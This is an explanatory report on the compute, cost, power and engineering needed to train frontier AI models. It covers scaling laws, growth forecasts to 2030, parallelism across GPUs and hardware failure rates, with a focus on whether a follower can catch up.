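# The growing cost of frontier AI training, and what it means for catching up

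## Two training runs compared: 128 GPUs and a million

Training is the part of building an AI model in which computers adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are good. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, is among the largest computing jobs anyone undertakes. A handful of companies can afford it, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

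When OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 in 2020, few organisations could have done the same. A university group could now repeat that run for about the price of a house. Repeating the largest run that has a public estimate would take well over a thousand times as much computing. A follower is a developer trying to reach what a leader already has. Whether it can close such a gap depends on chips, electricity, money, data and engineering skill. Most of these requirements follow from the amount of arithmetic that the training takes.

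### What a GPU does during training

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its parameters layer by layer, and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the first stage of training, the computer compares this prediction with the actual next token. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens.

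Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another's results. That suits a graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip first designed for drawing images that carries out thousands of operations at once. One arithmetic operation on a number is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip.

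As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work backwards from the error. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. A complete attempt is called a rollout. The model must generate each rollout token by token before it can learn from it, so much of the arithmetic in RL goes into producing rollouts rather than changing the parameters. That arithmetic runs on the same chips and counts towards the same total.

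A chip runs roughly twice as fast when it stores each number in half as many bits, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps large public databases on AI computing. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives its peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which works out to about 989 trillion (9.89 × 10¹⁴) with the 16-bit numbers used below. Dividing another chip's peak speed by the H100's converts it to H100-equivalents, so that chips of different speeds can be added together.

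No chip runs at peak speed for long, because it spends time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. The examples here assume 40%.

### The same formula at two sizes

Four numbers fix the size of a run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A cluster of 128 H100s fills sixteen ordinary AI servers. At 40% utilisation, each chip does 3.96 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, and the cluster does 5.06 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, training GPT-3 would take 6.2 million seconds, or about 72 days. That is about 221,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $0.44 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

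Now take a million of the same chips and run them for 100 days.

| | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 128 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
| Duration | 72 days | 100 days |
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| GPU-hours | 221,000 | 2.4 billion |
| Rent at $2 per GPU-hour | $0.44 million | $4.8 billion |
| Power | about 0.2 MW | about 1.4 GW |

The power figures are based on 1.4 kilowatts per H100, twice what the chip itself draws, to cover the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. That may be too low. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.44 at peak load, a factor it derived from Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. With that factor, the million chips would need 1.7 gigawatts.

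The large run uses about 11,000 times as much compute as the small one and would take roughly 2,100 years on 128 chips. A million H100s could do GPT-3's training computation in 13 minutes, if anyone could split the work among that many chips.

Running the small cluster for several years would not make up for its size, because chips go out of date. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. If the 128 H100s ran continuously for that long, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or twenty times the compute used to train GPT-3. Memory also limits the small cluster. Training commonly takes around 16 bytes of fast memory per parameter, and 128 H100s have about 10 terabytes in total. GPT-3 fits comfortably, but a model with ten trillion parameters would need about 160 terabytes, so the small cluster could train it only by moving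 most of it in and out of slower storage.

The comparison makes the large run look easier than it would be. It assumes that a million chips work together as efficiently as 128 do, which takes a great deal of engineering. It also assumes that a million chips can be rented, but the rental market barely exists at that size because somebody has to build the site first. Epoch AI records the H100's release price as $34,000, so the chips alone would cost $34 billion. The $4.8 billion is the price of using such a machine for 100 days, assuming that it exists and that its owner has other work for it afterwards.

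### The largest sites

AI data centres of this size now exist. The largest known, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has an estimated capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In theory, it could complete the large run in 67 days.

A single training run may use only part of a site's computing capacity. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the coding-tool company Cursor, and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, and even one company's share may be split among many jobs. *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models* (alby13, 2026) reports that Musk announced in April that the site was training seven models in parallel, the largest with ten trillion parameters. This is a personal blog, so the evidence is weak, but the claim is plausible. Epoch AI put the site at about 560,000 H100-equivalents that month, so an even split would have left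 each model 80,000.

The same caution applies to a company's whole fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to answering users' requests, and the other half went to research and development. Judging by 2024, most of the research and development compute was used for experiments, leaving the rest for the final training run that produces the released model.

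Developers spend so much on experiments because they want to know that the algorithm is right before committing to a long and costly run, according to Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic and is cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A large site can run many such tests. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could already do 23 runs of that size each month. The original run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days. A leader with such a site can try dozens of ideas at a scale where a small follower could not afford to try one.

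### The largest disclosed runs

The largest single training run for which there is a clear statement of chip count is that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. At the launch, OpenAI said it had used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas for its largest training run to date, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI gave the figure first, though press reports often attribute it to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called the run "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs".

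Within days, Huang posted on X that the hardware was "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that 400,000 more GPUs were on the way. PC Gamer wrongly took the 100,000 to be server racks. A rack of this type holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold over seven million, far more than any site has.

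A Blackwell GPU in these systems has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, so Astra's run used at least 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is about half of what Epoch AI estimates the Texas site held in May 2026. The run's total FLOP can't be calculated from the chip count alone, because it also depends on how long the run lasted, and Brockman would not discuss the model's size or architecture. If the run lasted 100 days at 40% utilisation, both of which are guesses, it took roughly 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

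Brockman's "first" applies to OpenAI only. Musk said in 2025 that xAI was operating 230,000 GPUs to train its Grok models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million H100 equivalent AI GPUs*. That figure covers a whole cluster, and the number of chips used to train any one model could be smaller.

The record measured in FLOP is older, because outsiders can estimate a run's total only when the developer discloses enough information. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. The largest run in its published summary is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That run would take more than 300 years on the 128-GPU cluster.

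Such estimates can be very loose. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI based its estimate on little more than a remark that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and its range is 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of nine. It labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Estimated differences of two or three times between frontier models therefore mean little, but the gap between any of them and GPT-3 is much larger than these errors. The million-chip run would use about seven times the compute estimated for Grok 4 and, on the guesses above, four times Astra's. It is larger than any run a developer has disclosed, but existing hardware could carry it out.

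### Repeating, matching and overtaking

People who talk about catching up in AI can mean quite different things, and the two runs help to separate them.

A follower may want to repeat a published result. GPT-3 is a convenient example because OpenAI described it in detail, including the number of parameters and the amount of text. Training it took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Repeating the run would take the same amount today, but chips have become faster and cheaper, so a follower who waits pays less. A follower may not even need the full amount, since better training methods now reach GPT-3's level of ability with less arithmetic.

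Matching the current frontier is a different task, because the leaders keep advancing while the follower works. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If a follower orders a site just large enough for today's largest run and the trend holds, the largest run will be 25 times bigger by the time the site opens. To catch up, the follower has to build for the frontier it expects in two years, and find the money before knowing whether the forecast is right. It can see how well OpenAI's Astra performs but must work out for itself how to match it, because OpenAI has not published for Astra what it published for GPT-3.

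Overtaking the leader requires still more compute, since a follower that grows only as fast as the leader stays behind by the same factor. If the leader's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the follower's grows by a larger factor *h*, and the follower starts *k* times behind, it catches up after ln *k* / ln(*h*/*g*) years. A follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and grows tenfold a year while the leader grows fivefold would need 3.3 years, and its compute would have to grow about 2,000-fold in that time. Few organisations could finance that, so a follower short of money has to hope that the leader slows down or that it can itself get more out of each FLOP.

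The formula equates compute with capability, but a model trained with more compute is not always more capable. xAI gave Grok 4 more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, as Transformer reported in 2025. Some observers in that report suspected that xAI lacked the improvements in training methods that its rivals had found through experiments. If they were right, xAI had caught up in chips but not in how to use them.

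## How fast the compute of frontier training grows, and what it buys

The best measurements of how much extra compute improves a model come from pretraining, where researchers track the loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text, so lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power of model size, of the amount of data and of compute. Researchers call these relationships scaling laws, and some of them held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

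### Splitting a budget between parameters and data

The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the final loss *L* to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of compute removes it. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The part above *E* is the reducible loss.

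Training takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP, so on a fixed budget a model twice as large can see only half as much text. At the best split, a small shift in either direction gains nothing. Raising *N* by 1% cuts the second term by about α%, and the matching 1% cut in *D* raises the third term by about β%. The two effects cancel when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

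If α and β are about equal, both powers are close to one half, and 100 times more compute should go into a model ten times larger trained on ten times more text. Kaplan and colleagues had instead advised using ten times more compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. Developers had followed that approach, training most large models on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used the same amount of compute. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb.

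At the best split, both penalties shrink at the same rate, so

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The original fit had α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, which makes the power 0.155. Halving the reducible loss then takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 88 times the compute. (The rounded exponents printed in the paper give 91.)

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart and found that the original curve fitted them poorly. The fitting software had stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed. The corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a power of 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. The original fit also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the optimum under the corrected fit is 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens,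 close to the model Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

The table extends the corrected curve far beyond the training runs used to fit it, so the lower rows are only illustrations. They describe ideal models on the curve, not the design of Grok 4 or any other real system.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP (Chinchilla) | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.157 | 1.97 |
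| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4's budget) | 2.3 trillion | 36 trillion | 0.047 | 1.86 |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (a forecast for 2030) | 50 trillion | 670 trillion | 0.016 | 1.83 |

Suppose a follower has equally good methods but a tenth of the leader's compute. On the corrected curve, its reducible loss is about 50% higher than the leader's, and that percentage stays the same as both increase their compute in proportion. But the absolute gap in loss shrinks, from 0.08 at Chinchilla's scale to 0.02 at Grok 4's. Whether the follower is catching up depends on how loss translates into capability.

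### What has changed since Chinchilla

The formula has held up well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes it as still the basis for applying scaling laws to pretraining. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the original analysis were ambiguous by up to 15%. They refitted the curve under three interpretations of the counts, and the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter each time. When they deliberately distorted the counts, most distortions had little effect, though adding a fixed number to every count could make the best ratio change with scale.

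Developers nonetheless often ignore the ratio. It minimises the loss for a given training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so training one on far more text than the ratio implies can save money overall. By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with about 2.5 times as much text and 26% more training compute, which is worthwhile if the model has many users.

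Researchers agree less about whether the exponents can be improved. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of today's models set the exponents, so near-term gains will come from the coefficients (*A* and *B* here). *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports better exponents from two changes, one of which is to grow a trained small model into a larger one instead of starting from scratch. The difference matters for catching up because a method that lowers both coefficients by the same factor saves the same share of compute at every size, so a follower that learns of it gains as much as the leader. A better exponent saves a larger share on larger runs, which would favour whoever has the most chips. The evidence for better exponents comes from fits to a public collection of web text, and it is not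 yet known whether they would hold at frontier scale.

Exponents from different papers are also easy to misread. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes a survey that lists Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute as 0.050. Their formula had no floor *E*, so the exponent describes the total loss, and halving the total loss would take about a million times the compute.

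Scaling laws help a follower partly because they let it use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. A ten-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10²² FLOP, which the 128-GPU cluster could do in eleven days.

Even much smaller models can reveal a scaling law, but only after a lot of tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on one GPU. They varied the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. They found no law with four combinations of hyperparameters per model size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Small errors still compound when the loss is extrapolated from such small models,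 so they recommend using them to compare designs rather than to forecast exact numbers.

### From loss to capability

The total loss in the table falls by only 7% while compute grows 350,000-fold, but the loss is an average per token, so small differences compound over a long text. The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.026, or 1.3%, below Gopher's. Over 1,000 tokens, that makes Chinchilla's probability for the whole text higher by a factor of about e²⁶, or more than a hundred billion. Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

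Long tasks magnify small improvements in a similar way. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from errors, it has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of finishing 138.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared compute with capability in two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They measured capability by time horizon, the length, in human working time, of the software tasks a model completes half the time. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, over about four orders of magnitude. If that relationship holds, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the time horizon by the same factor. A follower that stayed at a tenth of the leader's compute would then fall further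 behind in hours of work as both scaled up, even as the gap in loss narrowed. The evidence is thin, because it covers only two families, the team inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

However, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found that performance on particular tasks followed the expected trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and on some tasks larger models do worse.

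A 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on, may explain part of the disagreement. Models with the same pretraining data and the same loss had the same capabilities, even when their size and architecture differed. A developer can therefore use loss to compare its own models, but loss is a poor way to compare models from two companies that train on different text.

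The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has become a large part of training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many people despite its large pretraining run. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 but performed better, because reinforcement learning was then the cheaper way to improve a model.

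Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Forecasts based on pretraining loss alone would not have predicted this faster rise.

### Where the fivefold growth comes from

Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so it doubles every 5.2 months and has increased by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of four to six times a year. This growth trend covers the five largest language models at any time, so a single company can depart from it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. If the trend continues, the leaders will halve their reducible loss every 2.4 years on the corrected exponents, or every 2.8 years on the original ones.

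Epoch AI has also broken down the growth in training compute since 2018. Each year, the number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation may have added a little, but only 22 models had usable figures for it.

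These parts make up an overall growth rate of about 4.2 times a year, so they do not fully account for the newer figure of five times a year. Among the five largest models, the number of chips mattered more, contributing nearly half of the growth.

A follower can buy faster chips as they come out and run them for longer. Matching the number of chips that frontier developers use takes far more money, and will matter more once training runs stop getting longer.

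### Why a run should not last much beyond nine months

A developer that starts a long run commits itself to the chips and methods it has on the first day. If it waits, it can start with better ones but has less time before the planned release. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run of *T* years that must finish on a fixed date then achieves an effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the method) proportional to

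T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. If a run is already that long, starting it a month earlier loses more from using older chips and methods than it gains from the extra month of training.

Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% range is 6 to 14 months, mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be under six months. The calculation leaves out budget growth, on the grounds that a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way.

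Since 2020, frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and at that pace they would reach the limit around May 2027. The date is very uncertain, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth would lose that factor of 1.4 and slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth in the computing power used for frontier training runs at 2.4 times a year, close to the 2.3 times for the world's total stock of Nvidia chips. The computing power used for a run can grow faster than the stock only if the run takes a larger share of it. There is still some room for that, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier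 developers together probably used less than half.

### The forecast for 2030

In 2024, when the trend was about fourfold a year, Epoch AI asked whether it could continue to 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by then, as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 was above GPT-2. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 |
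|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Unavoidable delays in the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

The last constraint exists because many training steps have to wait for earlier ones, however many chips are available. Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint to limit growth. It forecast what would be technically possible, and left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

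So far, the largest training runs have kept up with the forecast. Its reference for a large run was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2024. Fourfold annual growth from there gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year later, and Grok 4 used about three times that. By September 2026 the trend reaches 8 × 10²⁶, close to the 8.5 × 10²⁶ that GPT-6 Astra would have used if the guesses about its training length and utilisation are right.

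To get from that figure for Astra to the forecast 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, the compute of the largest run would have to grow about 3.5 times a year. The supply of new chips is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the largest run grew only 2.5 times a year from Astra's level, it would reach about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2030, less than a quarter of the forecast.

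A developer could close that gap with a longer run on a larger share of its chips. Performing 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in nine months at 40% utilisation would take about 21 million H100-equivalents with 16-bit numbers, or about half as many with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI expected to be standard by 2030. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centres, should have 3.7 million by January 2028. If the capacity of the largest site then grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach 21 million around the end of 2029, and a nine-month run there could finish in the autumn of 2030. The forecast could still be met, but only if a company is willing to give most of such a site to one model for most of a year.

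A slowdown in compute would probably slow capability too. Whitfill and colleagues combined their power law with OpenAI's spending projections, which imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. In their model, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. These dates are based on the pace of progress up to 2025 and are now dated. They also assume that compute for experiments limits research, which rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips.

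Slower growth at the frontier reduces how much a follower's compute must grow to catch up. If the leader's compute grows 2.5 times a year, a follower that starts with a tenth as much and grows fivefold a year still needs 3.3 years to catch up, but its compute has to grow about 210-fold in that time instead of 2,000-fold. The follower would have to get the chips for this from the same market whose slow growth was holding the leader back.

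## Running one training job on hundreds of thousands of GPUs

A developer that has enough GPUs still has to make them work together on one model. The GPUs exchange results throughout training, and a fault in one can stop all the others. Communication and faults both become harder to manage as the cluster grows, so a follower that acquires 100,000 GPUs can't run them the way it ran its first 1,000.

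### Four ways to divide a training step

Training advances in steps. In each step, the cluster processes a batch of text, often several million tokens, and computes the gradient, the direction in which to adjust every parameter. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters and can't begin before this one ends, so developers have to find all their parallel work inside a single step. They combine four methods:

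| Method | What each GPU or group holds | What it sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and a share of the batch | Gradients for all parameters | Once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each layer's matrices | Partial results | After every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | A block of layers | The output of its last layer | Whenever text passes to the next block |
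| Expert parallelism | Some of the "experts" in each layer | Tokens for processing, then the results | Twice per layer |

In data parallelism, each copy of the model, called a replica, processes different text, and the replicas add up their gradients so that they all make the same adjustment. Each replica receives about two numbers per parameter per step, which for GPT-3 is 700 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A single GPU with a 400-gigabit network connection would need 14 seconds to receive that much data, but a replica spread over 64 such GPUs needs 0.2 seconds. Training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) call data parallelism "nearly free" and advise adding the other methods only when the model requires them.

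Tensor parallelism requires GPUs to exchange data far more often, so developers usually keep it within a group of GPUs joined by very fast links. An H100 server links eight GPUs this way, and a Blackwell rack links 72.

Pipeline parallelism sends little data but creates waiting time, because the second block of layers has nothing to do until the first has finished. With eight blocks and an undivided batch, each block would work an eighth of the time. Developers therefore cut the batch into *m* pieces and feed them in one after another. With *p* blocks, the idle share is

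(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

or 18% for eight blocks and 32 pieces. Newer schedules fill nearly all of the gaps by postponing some of the backward calculations, at the cost of extra memory.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through a few of the many alternative blocks in a layer. According to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used training library, the sizes and destinations of the transfers between GPUs depend on the text, which makes them hard to plan for.

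The traffic from each method grows with the number of ways it splits the work, while the number of GPUs is the product of all the splits. Combining methods therefore requires less communication than using any one alone for the same number of GPUs. The developers of Falcon-180B, an open-weight model from 2023, split its training 64 ways by data, eight by pipeline and eight by tensor, for a total of 4,096 GPUs.

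Chips can send data while they calculate, so communication adds no time as long as the arithmetic takes longer. Splitting the job across more GPUs leaves each with smaller pieces of work, and eventually the transfers take longer than the arithmetic. An H100 reads its own memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, about 67 times the speed of a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection. Even at that speed, it can't read numbers fast enough to stay busy when multiplying matrices much smaller than about 900 by 900.

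The slowest transfer also limits the speed of the whole job, as engineers from OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies explain in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026). Their protocol, MRC, spreads each transfer over more than a hundred paths and avoids congested ones. They also split each GPU's 800-gigabit connection into eight slower ones on parallel networks. Two layers of switches can then connect 131,072 GPUs, whereas three layers of a conventional design connect about 65,000. OpenAI and Microsoft have used MRC to train frontier models, including in a pretraining job on 75,000 GPUs. The team published the specification under an open licence, so a follower doesn't have to invent its own protocol.

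### Why more chips eventually stop helping

One way to keep more chips busy is to enlarge the batch. A gradient computed from a sample of text is only an estimate, and a larger sample makes it more accurate, so the developer can take bigger and fewer steps. This works up to a point called the critical batch size. Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 that

improvement per step = maximum improvement / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

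At a tenth of the critical batch size, doubling the batch raises the improvement per step by 83%, so nearly all the extra chips are useful. At the critical size, doubling the batch adds only 33%, and at ten times the critical size, only 5%. Beyond that point, the developer pays to process more text but saves hardly any steps. The critical size rises as a model improves, because the remaining errors are subtler and take more text to detect.

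Each training step also takes a minimum time, however many chips the model runs on. A layer involves roughly two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. With tensor parallelism, each multiplication has a delay of about 9 microseconds for starting the calculation and exchanging the results. A model with 120 layers therefore needs at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds, per step.

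GPT-3 has 96 layers, and with batches of 4 million tokens its training would take 75,000 steps. That puts the minimum training time at just over four minutes. A million H100s could in theory do the arithmetic in 13 minutes, which is within a factor of three of that minimum.

Larger models need more text and so more steps. With 20 tokens per parameter, a run can finish on time only if

(20 × parameters / batch size) × 4 × layers × delay ≤ duration

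Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates the largest model that could be trained in three months, assuming 120 layers and batches of 4 million tokens. The model would have about 400 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in roughly two billion steps.

Efficiency suffers long before that. The main estimate comes from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), which simulated three-month runs and searched for the best way to divide each one across GPUs. On H100s, utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP (7 × 10²⁸ for mixture-of-experts models). That is about 24 times the guess for GPT-6 Astra's run and six times the million-chip run.

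These estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred. The compute of a well-balanced run grows with the square of its parameter count, so in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula the limit depends on the squares of the batch size, the duration and the number of layers. They assumed that the critical batch size grows slowly, with the sixth root of training compute.

A few days before Epoch AI published its account of the paper, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, reported faster growth, roughly with the square root of the amount of text. Epoch AI gives their formula as

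critical batch size = 17.75 × D^0.47

where *D* is the number of training tokens. With this rule, Epoch AI found that utilisation would hold up until about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 150 times the original estimate. (The version in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) has a coefficient of 22.91, which would allow batches 29% larger.) For 36 trillion tokens, the amount that suits Grok 4's compute budget on the corrected Chinchilla curve, the critical batch would be about 42 million tokens. However, the models in the study had at most about 1.2 billion parameters, so nobody should lean hard on the formula at frontier scale.

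Better hardware could also raise the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that joining all the H100s with links as fast as those inside a server would raise it to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and cutting all delays tenfold as well would raise it to 5 × 10³¹. Racks of 72 linked GPUs provide part of this improvement. But faster chips need faster links just to keep the limit from falling. The H100's limit is slightly lower than that of its predecessor, the A100, because its arithmetic speed improved more than its connections did.

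The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 is ten times the original limit and well below the revised one. If the limit grows with the square of the run's duration, a nine-month run can be nine times larger than a three-month run, which raises even the original limit to 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Data movement will probably make a run of that size harder but not prevent it.

The same squared relationship also limits how quickly a follower can train a model. On the original estimate, a run of Astra's guessed size can't finish efficiently in less than about 19 days, and even that would take 1.3 million H100s. A rich follower could save months by using a bigger cluster, but if it tried to finish in less than a few weeks, it would be paying for idle chips.

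### Failures every few minutes

The simulations assumed that chips never break. Meta has published the best recent figures on how often they do, from Prometheus, its cluster in New Albany, Ohio, which already has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours while training the company's Muse Wonder models. At that rate, a cluster of 128 GPUs would run for 15 days between interruptions, a cluster of 100,000 for 28 minutes, and a cluster of a million for under three minutes. Meta has since raised the figure to more than 54,000 GPU-hours, which would give the 100,000-GPU cluster 32 minutes between interruptions.

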